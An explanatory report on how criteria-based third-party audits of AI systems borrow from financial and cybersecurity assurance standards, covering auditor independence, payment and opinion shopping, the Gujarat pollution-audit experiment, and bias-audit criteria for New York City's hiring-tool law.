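# Criteria-Based Third-Party Audits of AI Systems: Methods Borrowed from Financial and Cybersecurity Assurance, and Their Limits

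## What a criteria-based audit is and where the model comes from

In a criteria-based audit of an AI system, an independent outside auditor decides whether the system, or the company responsible for it, meets each requirement on a published list. The auditor works mostly from records that the company supplies, such as test results, policies and logs, and writes a report for customers, regulators and sometimes the public. Accountants developed the method to check financial statements and later applied it to other subjects, including the security of computer services. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that laws calling for AI audits, such as New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, have seldom explained how to perform one. AI auditors have therefore borrowed accountants' methods and vocabulary.

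### The parties and the elements

Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines it as work in which an auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion that gives other people more confidence in some piece of information than the company's word alone would.

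A criteria-based audit involves three parties. The auditee (the "responsible party") is responsible for the subject of the audit, the auditor (the "practitioner") examines it, and the "intended users" rely on the report. The auditee may be one of the intended users but cannot be the only one.

Take a company that sells software for screening job applications, much like the case that Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, describes in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. An employer who might buy the software wants to know whether it favors some groups of applicants. The vendor is the auditee and the employer is a user. The audit then has four elements:

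- **Subject:** how the software selects among applicants from different groups.
- **Criteria:** verifiable conditions that someone has stated beforehand, for instance that the vendor must calculate each group's selection rate from the past year's applications and publish the comparison.
- **Evidence:** the application records, the code for the calculation, the results, the minutes of the meeting that approved them.
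- **Conclusion:** the auditor's written statement on whether the vendor meets the criteria.

Suppose the software advances 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women, which is their selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 would also pass if the criterion only requires the vendor to publish the ratio, but it could fail if the criterion sets a minimum. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, says that an auditor can check whether selection rates stay within a stated tolerance but cannot audit the bare claim that a system is fair.

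The IAASB also separates the subject from the information about it. Here the subject is the software's treatment of applicants, and the information is the vendor's table of ratios. An auditor who works from the vendor's records reaches a conclusion about the table. The table contains a misstatement if, through error or intent, it differs from what correctly applying the criteria would have produced, including by omission. If the vendor had left twenty rejected women out of the file, the selection rate for women would have risen to 24 of 80, or 30 percent, and the reported ratio to 1.0. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence users' decisions, as this one surely would.

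Someone also has to commission the audit and someone has to do the measuring, and different organizations can fill these roles. In Brown's example, a developer is the auditee, a specialist technical firm runs the measurements, and a regulator both commissions the audit and relies on the report. The IAASB calls an engagement an attestation engagement when someone other than the auditor does the measuring, and a direct engagement when the auditor does it. AI auditors have loosely adapted this distinction as document review versus direct testing.

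### Three models

When a company's managers prepare its financial statements, they claim that the assets exist, that no transaction is missing and that the values are right. An auditor collects evidence for and against these claims and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly under an accounting framework, which supplies the criteria. Investors, lenders and regulators then use the opinion.

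Brown thinks this carries over to AI because an audit is defined by the relation between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. Brown also describes where the comparison is weaker. Unlike a set of accounts, an AI system's outputs vary from run to run and from one setting to another, and auditors have not agreed on how many outputs make a sufficient sample. AI auditors also often have to write the criteria before they can measure against them, whereas financial auditors can use accounting rules that their profession already accepts.

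ISAE 3000 (Revised) extends the financial auditor's way of working to assurance on matters other than historical financial information. The IAASB's examples include forecasts, the capacity of a facility, the effectiveness of an IT system and a company's compliance with the law. An AI system fits easily on this list. The standard has rules for conducting and reporting the work but no requirements for the subject itself, so the auditor must take the criteria from a law, a recognized body or a set developed for the engagement.

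People who are not accountants may also use ISAE 3000. This matters for AI auditing because much of the technical expertise is outside accounting firms. Non-accountants must meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants, and they may claim to have followed the standard only if they met every requirement relevant to the engagement. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) on the use of outside experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

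ISAE 3000 has had one large trial on algorithms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms they use to recommend and moderate content, and the European Commission benchmarked the audit method to ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the audit firms coped with procedural matters, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because they had almost no criteria to measure behavior against. Brown's own firm, BABL AI, had pressed the Commission to use ISAE 3000, which makes Brown's praise for the framework less credible than the admission that criteria were missing.

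The third model comes from cybersecurity. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants, describes a family of services called SOC on its *System and Organization Controls* page. A SOC 2 report covers the controls of a company that runs systems for others, such as a cloud host. Controls are the procedures and mechanisms that prevent or detect failures. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the report contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion about the controls, and the auditor's opinion on both. The AICPA publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

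SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, from six to eighteen months according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout. Suppose the hiring software vendor requires a named manager to approve each new version before release. A Type 1 report dated March 1 could establish that this rule was in place and made sense. For a Type 2 report covering March through August, the auditor would also check whether the manager had approved the versions released in that period. Neither report would cover impact ratios, because none of the five categories deals with fairness between groups of applicants.

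Accountants are now extending this model to AI. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with a separate AI standard called AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A year earlier, a joint paper by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart had urged accountants to help write the criteria for AI assurance (summarized in NYSSCPA, *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*), a role in which the profession has an obvious commercial interest.

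### Which rules bind whom

AI auditors adopt most of what they take from these models by choice. For example, *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public companies' auditors. It is binding in PCAOB audits of financial statements and the controls behind them. The PCAOB files new standards with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as proposed rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC published one such filing for comment in 2024. Lam and colleagues recommend AS 1105 for training AI auditors and model their own evidence checks on it by analogy, but a firm that ignored it when auditing hiring software would break no PCAOB rule.

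Accountants perform SOC 2 examinations under the AICPA's attestation standards, which Brown considers equivalent in substance to ISAE 3000. The AICPA standards may soon change. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*, the AICPA's standard-setters released a proposed revision, partly with new areas of assurance in mind, for comment until June 30, 2026.

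Lam and colleagues make two passing errors that are common in writing on AI audits. They cite ISAE 3000 for the contents of a financial audit report, but that standard expressly excludes audits of financial statements, which the IAASB covers in a separate series, the International Standards on Auditing. They also credit the IAASB with the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which are written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The second error confuses the rules for preparing accounts with the rules for checking them. In an AI audit, too, the list of requirements and the auditor's method are separate documents.

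| Document | Who issues it | Who follows it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS | IASB | Companies, when they prepare financial statements |
| International Standards on Auditing | IAASB | Auditors of financial statements |
| AS 1105 | PCAOB | Auditors under the US regulator, when they gather evidence |
| ISAE 3000 (Revised) | IAASB | Auditors of almost anything else |
| Trust Services Criteria | AICPA | Service companies and their auditors, as the yardstick for controls in SOC 2 |

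### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can offer two levels of assurance, which the IAASB defines by the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still increase users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential."

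The wording of the auditor's conclusion shows the level of assurance. A reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with the relevant law. A limited-assurance conclusion is negative. The auditor writes that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach. How much a reader can rely on the negative form depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

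To give reasonable assurance on the hiring vendor's table of ratios, the auditor would have to evaluate the design of the vendor's controls over how staff produced the table, and do more than ask those staff whether the controls were in place. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider how the vendor prepared the table, and investigate further if something suggests a material misstatement. What counts as material is the same at both levels, and criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. An auditor who has accepted a reasonable-assurance engagement may not switch to limited assurance because the evidence turned out to be insufficient.

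Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test only a selection of items, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is, in the IAASB's phrase, "persuasive rather than conclusive."

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues adapted the accountants' model to AI and called it a "criterion audit." They define it as an independent external evaluation that uses criteria to determine whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a normative framework, meaning a law or standard that sets out how the system ought to be. The system must satisfy every criterion, and each criterion must be precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit.

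They attach four conditions. The criteria must be standardized and public, so that readers can see what the auditor measured. The audit's purpose must be to establish compliance with a normative framework, which keeps the scope narrow and makes audits comparable. Auditors must have standardized training and accreditation and be held to professional standards of ethics and quality. The results must be public, if only in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets.

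This is stricter about public disclosure than the accountants' rules. ISAE 3000 requires that intended users have access to the criteria, but the auditor may set them out in the report, and some criteria are available only within an industry. SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know the system, though there is a shorter version for general use, SOC 3. A vendor could therefore hold a sound ISAE 3000 or SOC 2 report that would not qualify as a criterion audit.

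The training condition was largely an aspiration in 2024, when Lam and colleagues wrote that auditors mostly learned on the job. Credentials have multiplied since, but Brown still counts combining assurance skills with technical knowledge of AI among the field's unsolved problems. All the contributors to the 2024 paper, including Brown, worked for BABL AI, which had been selling audits of this type since 2022. They declare that interest in the paper.

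### What falls outside the definition

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to discover how it fails. They follow whatever looks promising rather than a fixed list of requirements, and their best findings are often failures that nobody had thought to list. Because there is no such list, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the system meets any particular standard. An audit criterion may require a developer to commission red-teaming, in which case the auditor checks whether it took place and what the developer did with the findings.

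Journalists and campaigners usually investigate systems without formal access, as ProPublica's reporters did in 2016 with Amazon's pricing algorithm. Lam and colleagues regard such work as valuable for exposing flaws and pressing companies to fix them, but it does not produce certification. Its advantage over a document-based audit is that it does not depend on the company's records.

In an internal audit, the company's staff, or contractors without strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, evaluate the system. US banks' model evaluations under Federal Reserve guidance are an example. Companies usually carry out impact assessments internally too, and these produce a ranked list of risks rather than a pass or fail result. Internal audits and impact assessments can both supply evidence for an outside auditor.

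Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, is closer to a criteria-based audit because an outside body measures the company against published requirements. But those requirements concern governance, policies and documentation. Brown notes that a company can have excellent paperwork and still deploy a hiring model with biased results.

Sources use "audit" and "assurance" differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a retrospective check on a system's outcomes and use "assurance" for a broader, more constructive review that also covers how the system was built. The IAASB treats an audit of financial statements as one type of assurance engagement. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that she avoids "AI audit" because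 it can also mean an auditor who uses AI. "Assurance" is also a difficult term because it is regulated in many places, and her company calls its product an "evaluation report."

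## Accepting the engagement: independence, payment and scope

Under ISAE 3000, an audit firm may accept an engagement only if it expects to satisfy the ethical rules, including those on independence, its team has the necessary skills, and it has agreed on the terms with the client. In an AI audit, the terms specify which version of the system the auditor will examine, and whether the auditor will test it or review the vendor's own tests. Even a careful audit is of little use to readers of the report if the auditor had a reason to please the client or examined different software from what customers are running.

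### Independence and competence

Lam and colleagues call an auditor independent if the auditor has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit but rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. New York City's rule on hiring tools sets a minimum standard by excluding any auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in a company that develops, distributes or uses it.

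Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose stricter rules for auditors of the most advanced AI developers:

- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The firm keeps its audits strictly separate from consulting.
- The lead auditor owns no shares directly in the auditee, and everyone else on the team discloses any they own.
- People who move between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
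- No single client provides a large part of the firm's revenue.

The revenue rule would be hard to apply. Other professions typically limit one client's share to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the White House's statement that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. A firm that audited all six for equal fees and had no other clients would earn almost 17 percent of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher for this market unless auditors also take on other work.

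Independence is also hard to combine with expertise, because many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized evaluation groups and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. They would therefore let a recent employee of an AI company do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. They admit that a lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Skills also go out of date, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

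### Opinion shopping

A company that can choose its auditor can look for one who is likely to approve, which accountants call opinion shopping. Suppose the hiring software vendor asks two firms for a quote. One wants to recalculate the impact ratios from the raw application data and interview the engineers, while the other wants only the finished table and a signed statement. The second quote will be lower and the result more predictable, so the vendor can end up with the weaker audit without intending any fraud. Lam and colleagues write that little stops AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win business, and that a firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires is at a commercial disadvantage.

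Evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access. Developers take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model. This pressure exists even when the developer pays nothing. Most contracts are confidential, and some developers do not disclose who evaluated their systems, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company changed auditors after a bad result.

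Standard contract terms can help protect auditors' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups formed in December 2025, has issued a standard called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars pay that depends on results. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets out similar terms for its assessments of clinical AI. The assessors fix the scoring criteria before they look at the system's outputs, and the applicant may correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. Such terms limit the client's influence during an audit, but they do not stop a disappointed client from hiring a different auditor next time.

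### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditees choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports, but the plants still chose and paid them.

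In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the existing one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
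| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator did little | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of readings ("back-checks") |

The usual price was too low to pay for real measurements at most plants, and the results suggest that auditors often made up their figures. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors under the usual system reported only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit. When the colleges took their own readings at a sample of these plants, 59 percent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' figures.

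Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the usual system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so their incentives mattered, not just which firms took part.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent. The plants had good reason to respond, since the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. It had disconnected about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

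Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the reform produced its effects, because they introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. The same researchers' report for their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a separate arm of the study, which tested whether more government inspections would work as well. In a preliminary analysis, doubling the number of inspections brought more warnings but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers estimated that the audit reform cost roughly $580 extra per plant per year, including $180 for the back-checks.

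The regulator approved the new rules in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. But AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and the failure of Gujarat's formal safeguards suggests that independence rules may fail if the auditee still chooses the auditor, though the remedy is harder to transfer to AI.

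Back-checks worked because pollution has a standard measurement and a numerical limit, and because a second team could visit the same chimney, typically ten days later. An impact ratio is similar, since two competent auditors with the same application data should get the same number. But auditors have to judge whether a company's risk assessment is adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. A back-check must also return to the original source of the data, because a second auditor who only rereads the table the vendor gave the first will miss the same false data.

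Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Audits of hiring software could perhaps support such a market, but a lottery among the few groups that can evaluate a frontier model might send a specialist in biological risk to examine deceptive behavior. These groups may also be less prone to false reporting. Duflo and colleagues speculate that Gujarat's largest plants had less need of the reform because their auditors were large, mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. Many frontier AI evaluators are non-profits too, but they depend on developers for access, which gives them a different reason to be lenient.

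Accurate reports also have to lead to consequences. New York City requires an employer to have a recent bias audit of a hiring tool it uses and publish a summary, but the tool does not have to pass. Making audits more truthful under such a law would inform applicants and might embarrass some employers, but it would not stop employers from using biased tools.

### Should the auditee pay?

Letting companies pay for their own audits has practical advantages. The funding grows with the number of systems that need auditing, and taxpayers do not have to provide it. A company that picks its own auditor can choose one that has the right expertise and that it trusts with trade secrets. Financial auditing has long worked this way. Philanthropy, which supports much of the evaluation of frontier AI, is too small and unpredictable to replace company money, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund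 Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

The case against having companies pay their own auditors rests on evidence from Gujarat and from other industries. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other working for investors. Their ratings differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

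Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives: payment by insurers, a common fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy. They think insurers are promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. However, an insurer has less reason to care about harms its policies do not cover, which may include unfairness to rejected job applicants. Under the Tech Policy Press proposal, frontier developers would pool money in an assessment fund that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. That would weaken the financial tie between each developer and its auditor, but the industry as a whole could still favor lenient auditors if it controlled the fund. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study.

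Much of this argument confuses who pays for the audit with who chooses the auditor. Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they have no say in who audits them. An AI regulator could copy this without new funding, as long as it had a pool of qualified auditors to draw from.

### What exactly the auditor examines

Lam and colleagues begin an audit with scoping, in which the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and what tests it has undergone. The agreed scope should identify the model version, its settings, the surrounding software and the period covered, because changing any of these can change the result.

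Suppose the hiring software gives each applicant a score. At a cut-off of 70 points, it advances 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. A customer with fewer vacancies raises the cut-off to 85, and now 10 men and 5 women advance. The ratio has dropped to 0.5 with the same model, so an audit at the first cut-off is of very little use to that customer.

The surrounding software can matter as much. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first. If the auditor counts everyone on the list as "selected," the selection rates for men and women may look equal even if most of the women are on page three.

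An audit can satisfy New York's law for a year, during which a vendor might release several new versions. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the version and settings it applies to and the changes that would cause it to lapse. AI auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change should require a new audit. They also have to confirm that the version they examined is the one in use.

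An auditee can also influence the outcome through the audit's scope. A vendor could submit only the product most likely to pass and then advertise that it has "passed an independent audit." Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope when they find a problem, and would have them report what they left out and why, including any refusal of access. In a fixed-price audit, widening the scope costs the auditor money, so the contract should specify who pays for the extra work.

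### Document review or direct testing

The auditor must also choose between judging the vendor's own tests (document review) and running the tests itself (direct testing). Lam and colleagues argue that document review is more efficient, especially for a company with dozens or hundreds of algorithms and an internal audit team that already documents them, but that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping because the auditor has to produce its own results.

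They also argue that document review makes the auditor more independent, because an auditor reviewing someone else's tests has no work of their own to defend. An auditor who runs the tests may lack the distance to judge how rigorous they were.

This argument is weak. Under document review the tests come from the vendor, which has much more to gain from a good result than the auditor does, even though people tend to overrate their own work. ISAE 3000 explicitly allows direct engagements, so accountants do not treat measurement by the auditor as a breach of independence in itself. The tester can also be separated from the judge without leaving the tests to the vendor. The auditor can have a specialist firm run them, or a second auditor can repeat a sample, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Lam and colleagues' firm, BABL AI, also benefits from the argument because it sells document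 reviews. New York's law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. Under the criteria Lam and colleagues wrote for that law, the vendor analyzes its own tool and the auditor evaluates the analysis.

Even direct testing by the auditor protects readers only if the auditor has a reason to do it honestly. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to take the pollution readings themselves, but many apparently did not.

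The choice can differ between criteria. If a criterion requires a named manager to approve each release, the evidence is in the company's records and there is nothing in the software to test. If a criterion sets a minimum impact ratio, the auditor can run the software on a set of applications or at least recalculate the ratio from the raw data. Lam and colleagues allow for such hybrids, and a sensible auditor would spend the testing budget on the criteria where a false record would do the most harm.

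### Who checks the auditors

Auditors of US public companies answer to the PCAOB. According to *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, a congressional report recommended an independent overseer in the 1970s, after the Penn Central railroad collapsed, but the profession resisted. Congress created the PCAOB only in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Its inspectors select audits partly by risk and partly at random, read parts of the auditors' working papers, and examine each firm's quality controls. In 2024 they inspected 171 firms and parts of 803 audits. The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm and can take enforcement action. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so here too the industry pays without choosing its inspector. The board member credits inspections with dramatically improving audit quality, but says the profession still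 needs a definition of it.

PCAOB inspections do not cover SOC 2 reports. The US accounting firms that issue them undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work about every three years. If a firm does SOC 2 work, the sample must include some SOC 2 engagements. The firm under review usually picks its own reviewer, which creates a milder form of the original conflict of interest.

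Bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 can seek accreditation from a national organization, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in the United Kingdom. The accreditor examines their procedures and staff qualifications and watches some of their audits. Certification bodies can operate without accreditation, so a buyer needs to look for the accreditor's name on the certificate.

No equivalent body oversees AI auditors as such, and AEF-1 is voluntary. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues called for a body modeled on the PCAOB that could inspect AI auditors and revoke their accreditation, and for a multi-tier accreditation program. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI. Such a body would oversee these organizations, but they would also benefit from the demand for audits.

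Illinois passed an AI safety law that requires an audit by a profession that does not exist, according to the Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a similar loophole in the White House accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The accord's timetable adds to the difficulty, because the six companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the dates they have set for control standards are in January.

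## Choosing or writing the criteria

Accountants settle the criteria before they accept the work, whereas the White House accord reversed that order. The IAASB allows an auditor to accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist and the report's users will have access to them. If none exist, someone has to write them, and their choices determine much of the result before the auditor has seen any evidence.

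### Five tests

ISAE 3000 sets five tests for suitable criteria. The table paraphrases the definitions from the ICAEW, the professional body of chartered accountants in England and Wales, and applies them to the vendor of hiring software.

| Test | Meaning | A criterion that passes | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It helps users of the report make a decision | The vendor publishes each group's selection rate | The vendor trained the model on at least a million applications |
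| Completeness | It omits nothing that could affect the conclusion | Impact ratios cover every combination of race and sex | Impact ratios cover race and sex separately |
| Reliability | Similarly qualified auditors would reach much the same result | Each rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied in the past year | The software is not significantly biased |
| Neutrality | It does not tilt the conclusion | The vendor calculates ratios at the cut-off most customers use | The vendor calculates ratios at any cut-off it likes |
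| Understandability | Users can tell what the conclusion means | A named manager approves each version in writing before release | The Kullback–Leibler divergence between groups' scores is below 0.1 |

The criterion that fails on completeness can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose the software advances 20 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 20 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, 30 percent, and so do white and Black applicants. Both impact ratios are therefore 1.0, yet Black women are half as likely to advance as white women.

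Two auditors would calculate the same Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, but few employers would know whether 0.1 is good or bad. The auditor could fix that with an explanation. The criterion "not significantly biased" is harder to fix because it addresses what the employer wants to know, but any version precise enough for two auditors to agree on will cover less. The IAASB leaves auditors to judge how much weight to give each test in a given engagement.

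How much an auditor must check the criteria also depends on where they came from. If a law prescribes them, or a recognized body issued them after an open process, the auditor may presume that they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. The auditor has to check more when the criteria come from an academic paper, as those of Lam and colleagues do, or from a company that developed them as a product.

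### From a law to a list

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much work it takes to turn a law into a set of criteria. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the final rule took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

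The audit must at least analyze disparate impact, a gap between groups' outcomes, whether intended or not. The summary must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

This tells an auditor what to publish but not how to judge whether the figures are any good. To write criteria for judging them, Lam and colleagues worked backward from the impact ratio to the decisions behind it. Before calculating the ratio, a vendor must decide which software to measure, whose applications to include, which groups to distinguish, what counts as being selected, and which group to compare the others with. Each decision can change the result, so eight criteria (Q) cover the calculation. Three more on governance (G) and three on risk assessment (R) cover the company itself.

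| | The vendor must | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Q.A | Define the tool | Which automated parts the analysis covers, if there are several |
| Q.B | Define and describe the dataset | Data from within a year of the analysis; if the vendor used test data, proof that it had too few real applications |
| Q.C | Define the demographic categories | At least race/ethnicity and gender; how the vendor obtained the data; which categories it left out |
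| Q.D | Define positive and negative outcomes | Reasons for the definition, and the settings that affect it |
| Q.E | Define the rate | The share of a group with a positive outcome, or the share scoring above the median |
| Q.F | Identify favored and disfavored groups | All combinations of race and gender; how many applicants are of unknown group |
| Q.G | Disclose impact ratios for all disfavored groups | Margins of error; an explanation of any ratio below 0.8 |
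| Q.H | Calculate statistical significance | One prescribed test for samples of 30 or more, another for smaller ones |
| G.A | Have a party accountable for disparate-impact risks | Preferably a committee, though one person will do |
| G.B | Define that party's duties | Responsibility for the risks and influence over the product |
| G.C | Show that the party carried out its duties | Evidence from before the audit began |
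| R.A | Complete a risk assessment | One less than a year old |
| R.B | Identify risks of bias | Risks at every stage of the system's life, and who might be affected |
| R.C | Evaluate those risks | Several stakeholders' perspectives; ratings of, for example, likelihood and severity |

The 0.8 threshold and the significance test come from outside the city's law. The threshold is the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines on employee selection, and Lam and colleagues base the significance test on the same guidelines. Neither is a pass mark, so a vendor with a ratio of 0.5 can satisfy Q.G if it discloses the figure and adequately explains why the group is at a disadvantage.

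Other parts rest on conversations with officials. The city's published FAQ prohibits vendors from inferring applicants' race or gender. But in a public question session and later exchanges, regulators indicated that inference might be acceptable for test data, so Lam and colleagues added sub-criteria for that case. An auditor who had read only the FAQ might fail a vendor that Lam and colleagues would pass, an inconsistency of the kind the reliability test is supposed to prevent.

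### Two criteria in detail

Q.D applies when the vendor reports selection rates. It has four sub-criteria:

- **Q.D.1:** The vendor justifies its definition of a positive outcome.
- **Q.D.2:** If the outcome depends on a score threshold, the vendor justifies the threshold.
- **Q.D.3:** The vendor lists every setting that customers can change and states which ones affect positive outcomes. For each of those, it discloses how far customers can change the setting, gives the default value and justifies it.
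- **Q.D.4:** The vendor discloses the settings it used for the analysis.

Suppose 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women get past the software's cut-off, and employers then interview 12 of the men and 6 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.8 if a positive outcome means getting past the cut-off, but 0.5 if it means getting an interview. The vendor could argue that the software is not responsible for whom recruiters chose to interview. An employer could reply that the recruiters took the candidates with the highest scores. Lam and colleagues leave such disputes to an auditor who knows data science and has worked on algorithmic bias.

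Q.D.3 also covers a customer who raises the cut-off from 70 to 85 points, which lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.5. The vendor must disclose that customers can do this and justify its default. However, nothing in Q.D requires the vendor to calculate the ratio at 85, so the customer learns that the published ratio may not apply without learning the correct one.

G.B concerns the powers of the person or committee accountable for disparate impact. G.B.1 requires that their duties include owning, managing and monitoring the risks. G.B.2 requires that they have influence over changes to the product, in line with "effective challenge," which the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on banks' models defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. An ethics officer whose objections the engineers can ignore would not meet G.B.2.

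The vendor can submit the committee's charter as evidence, and members can describe their work to the auditor. The charter shows only that the committee has the power on paper. G.C also requires the committee to have carried out its duties before the audit began, but it sets no minimum period, so a committee created a month earlier might pass on the basis of one well-documented meeting. A demanding auditor would look for a release that the committee had delayed or altered.

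### Why the list goes beyond the law

The governance and risk assessment criteria have no basis in the text of Local Law 144. Lam and colleagues included them partly because they agree with much of the research literature that a purely mathematical analysis misses many of the ways algorithms discriminate. They also think the calculation itself is unreliable if the company has not thought about what could go wrong. In their example of the hiring tool with several pages of candidates, an auditor who read about the problem in the risk assessment could alert the colleague checking the impact ratios, who would ask whether the vendor's definition of "selected" made sense. Finally, they say their own audit work has convinced them that companies need a designated body to manage these risks.

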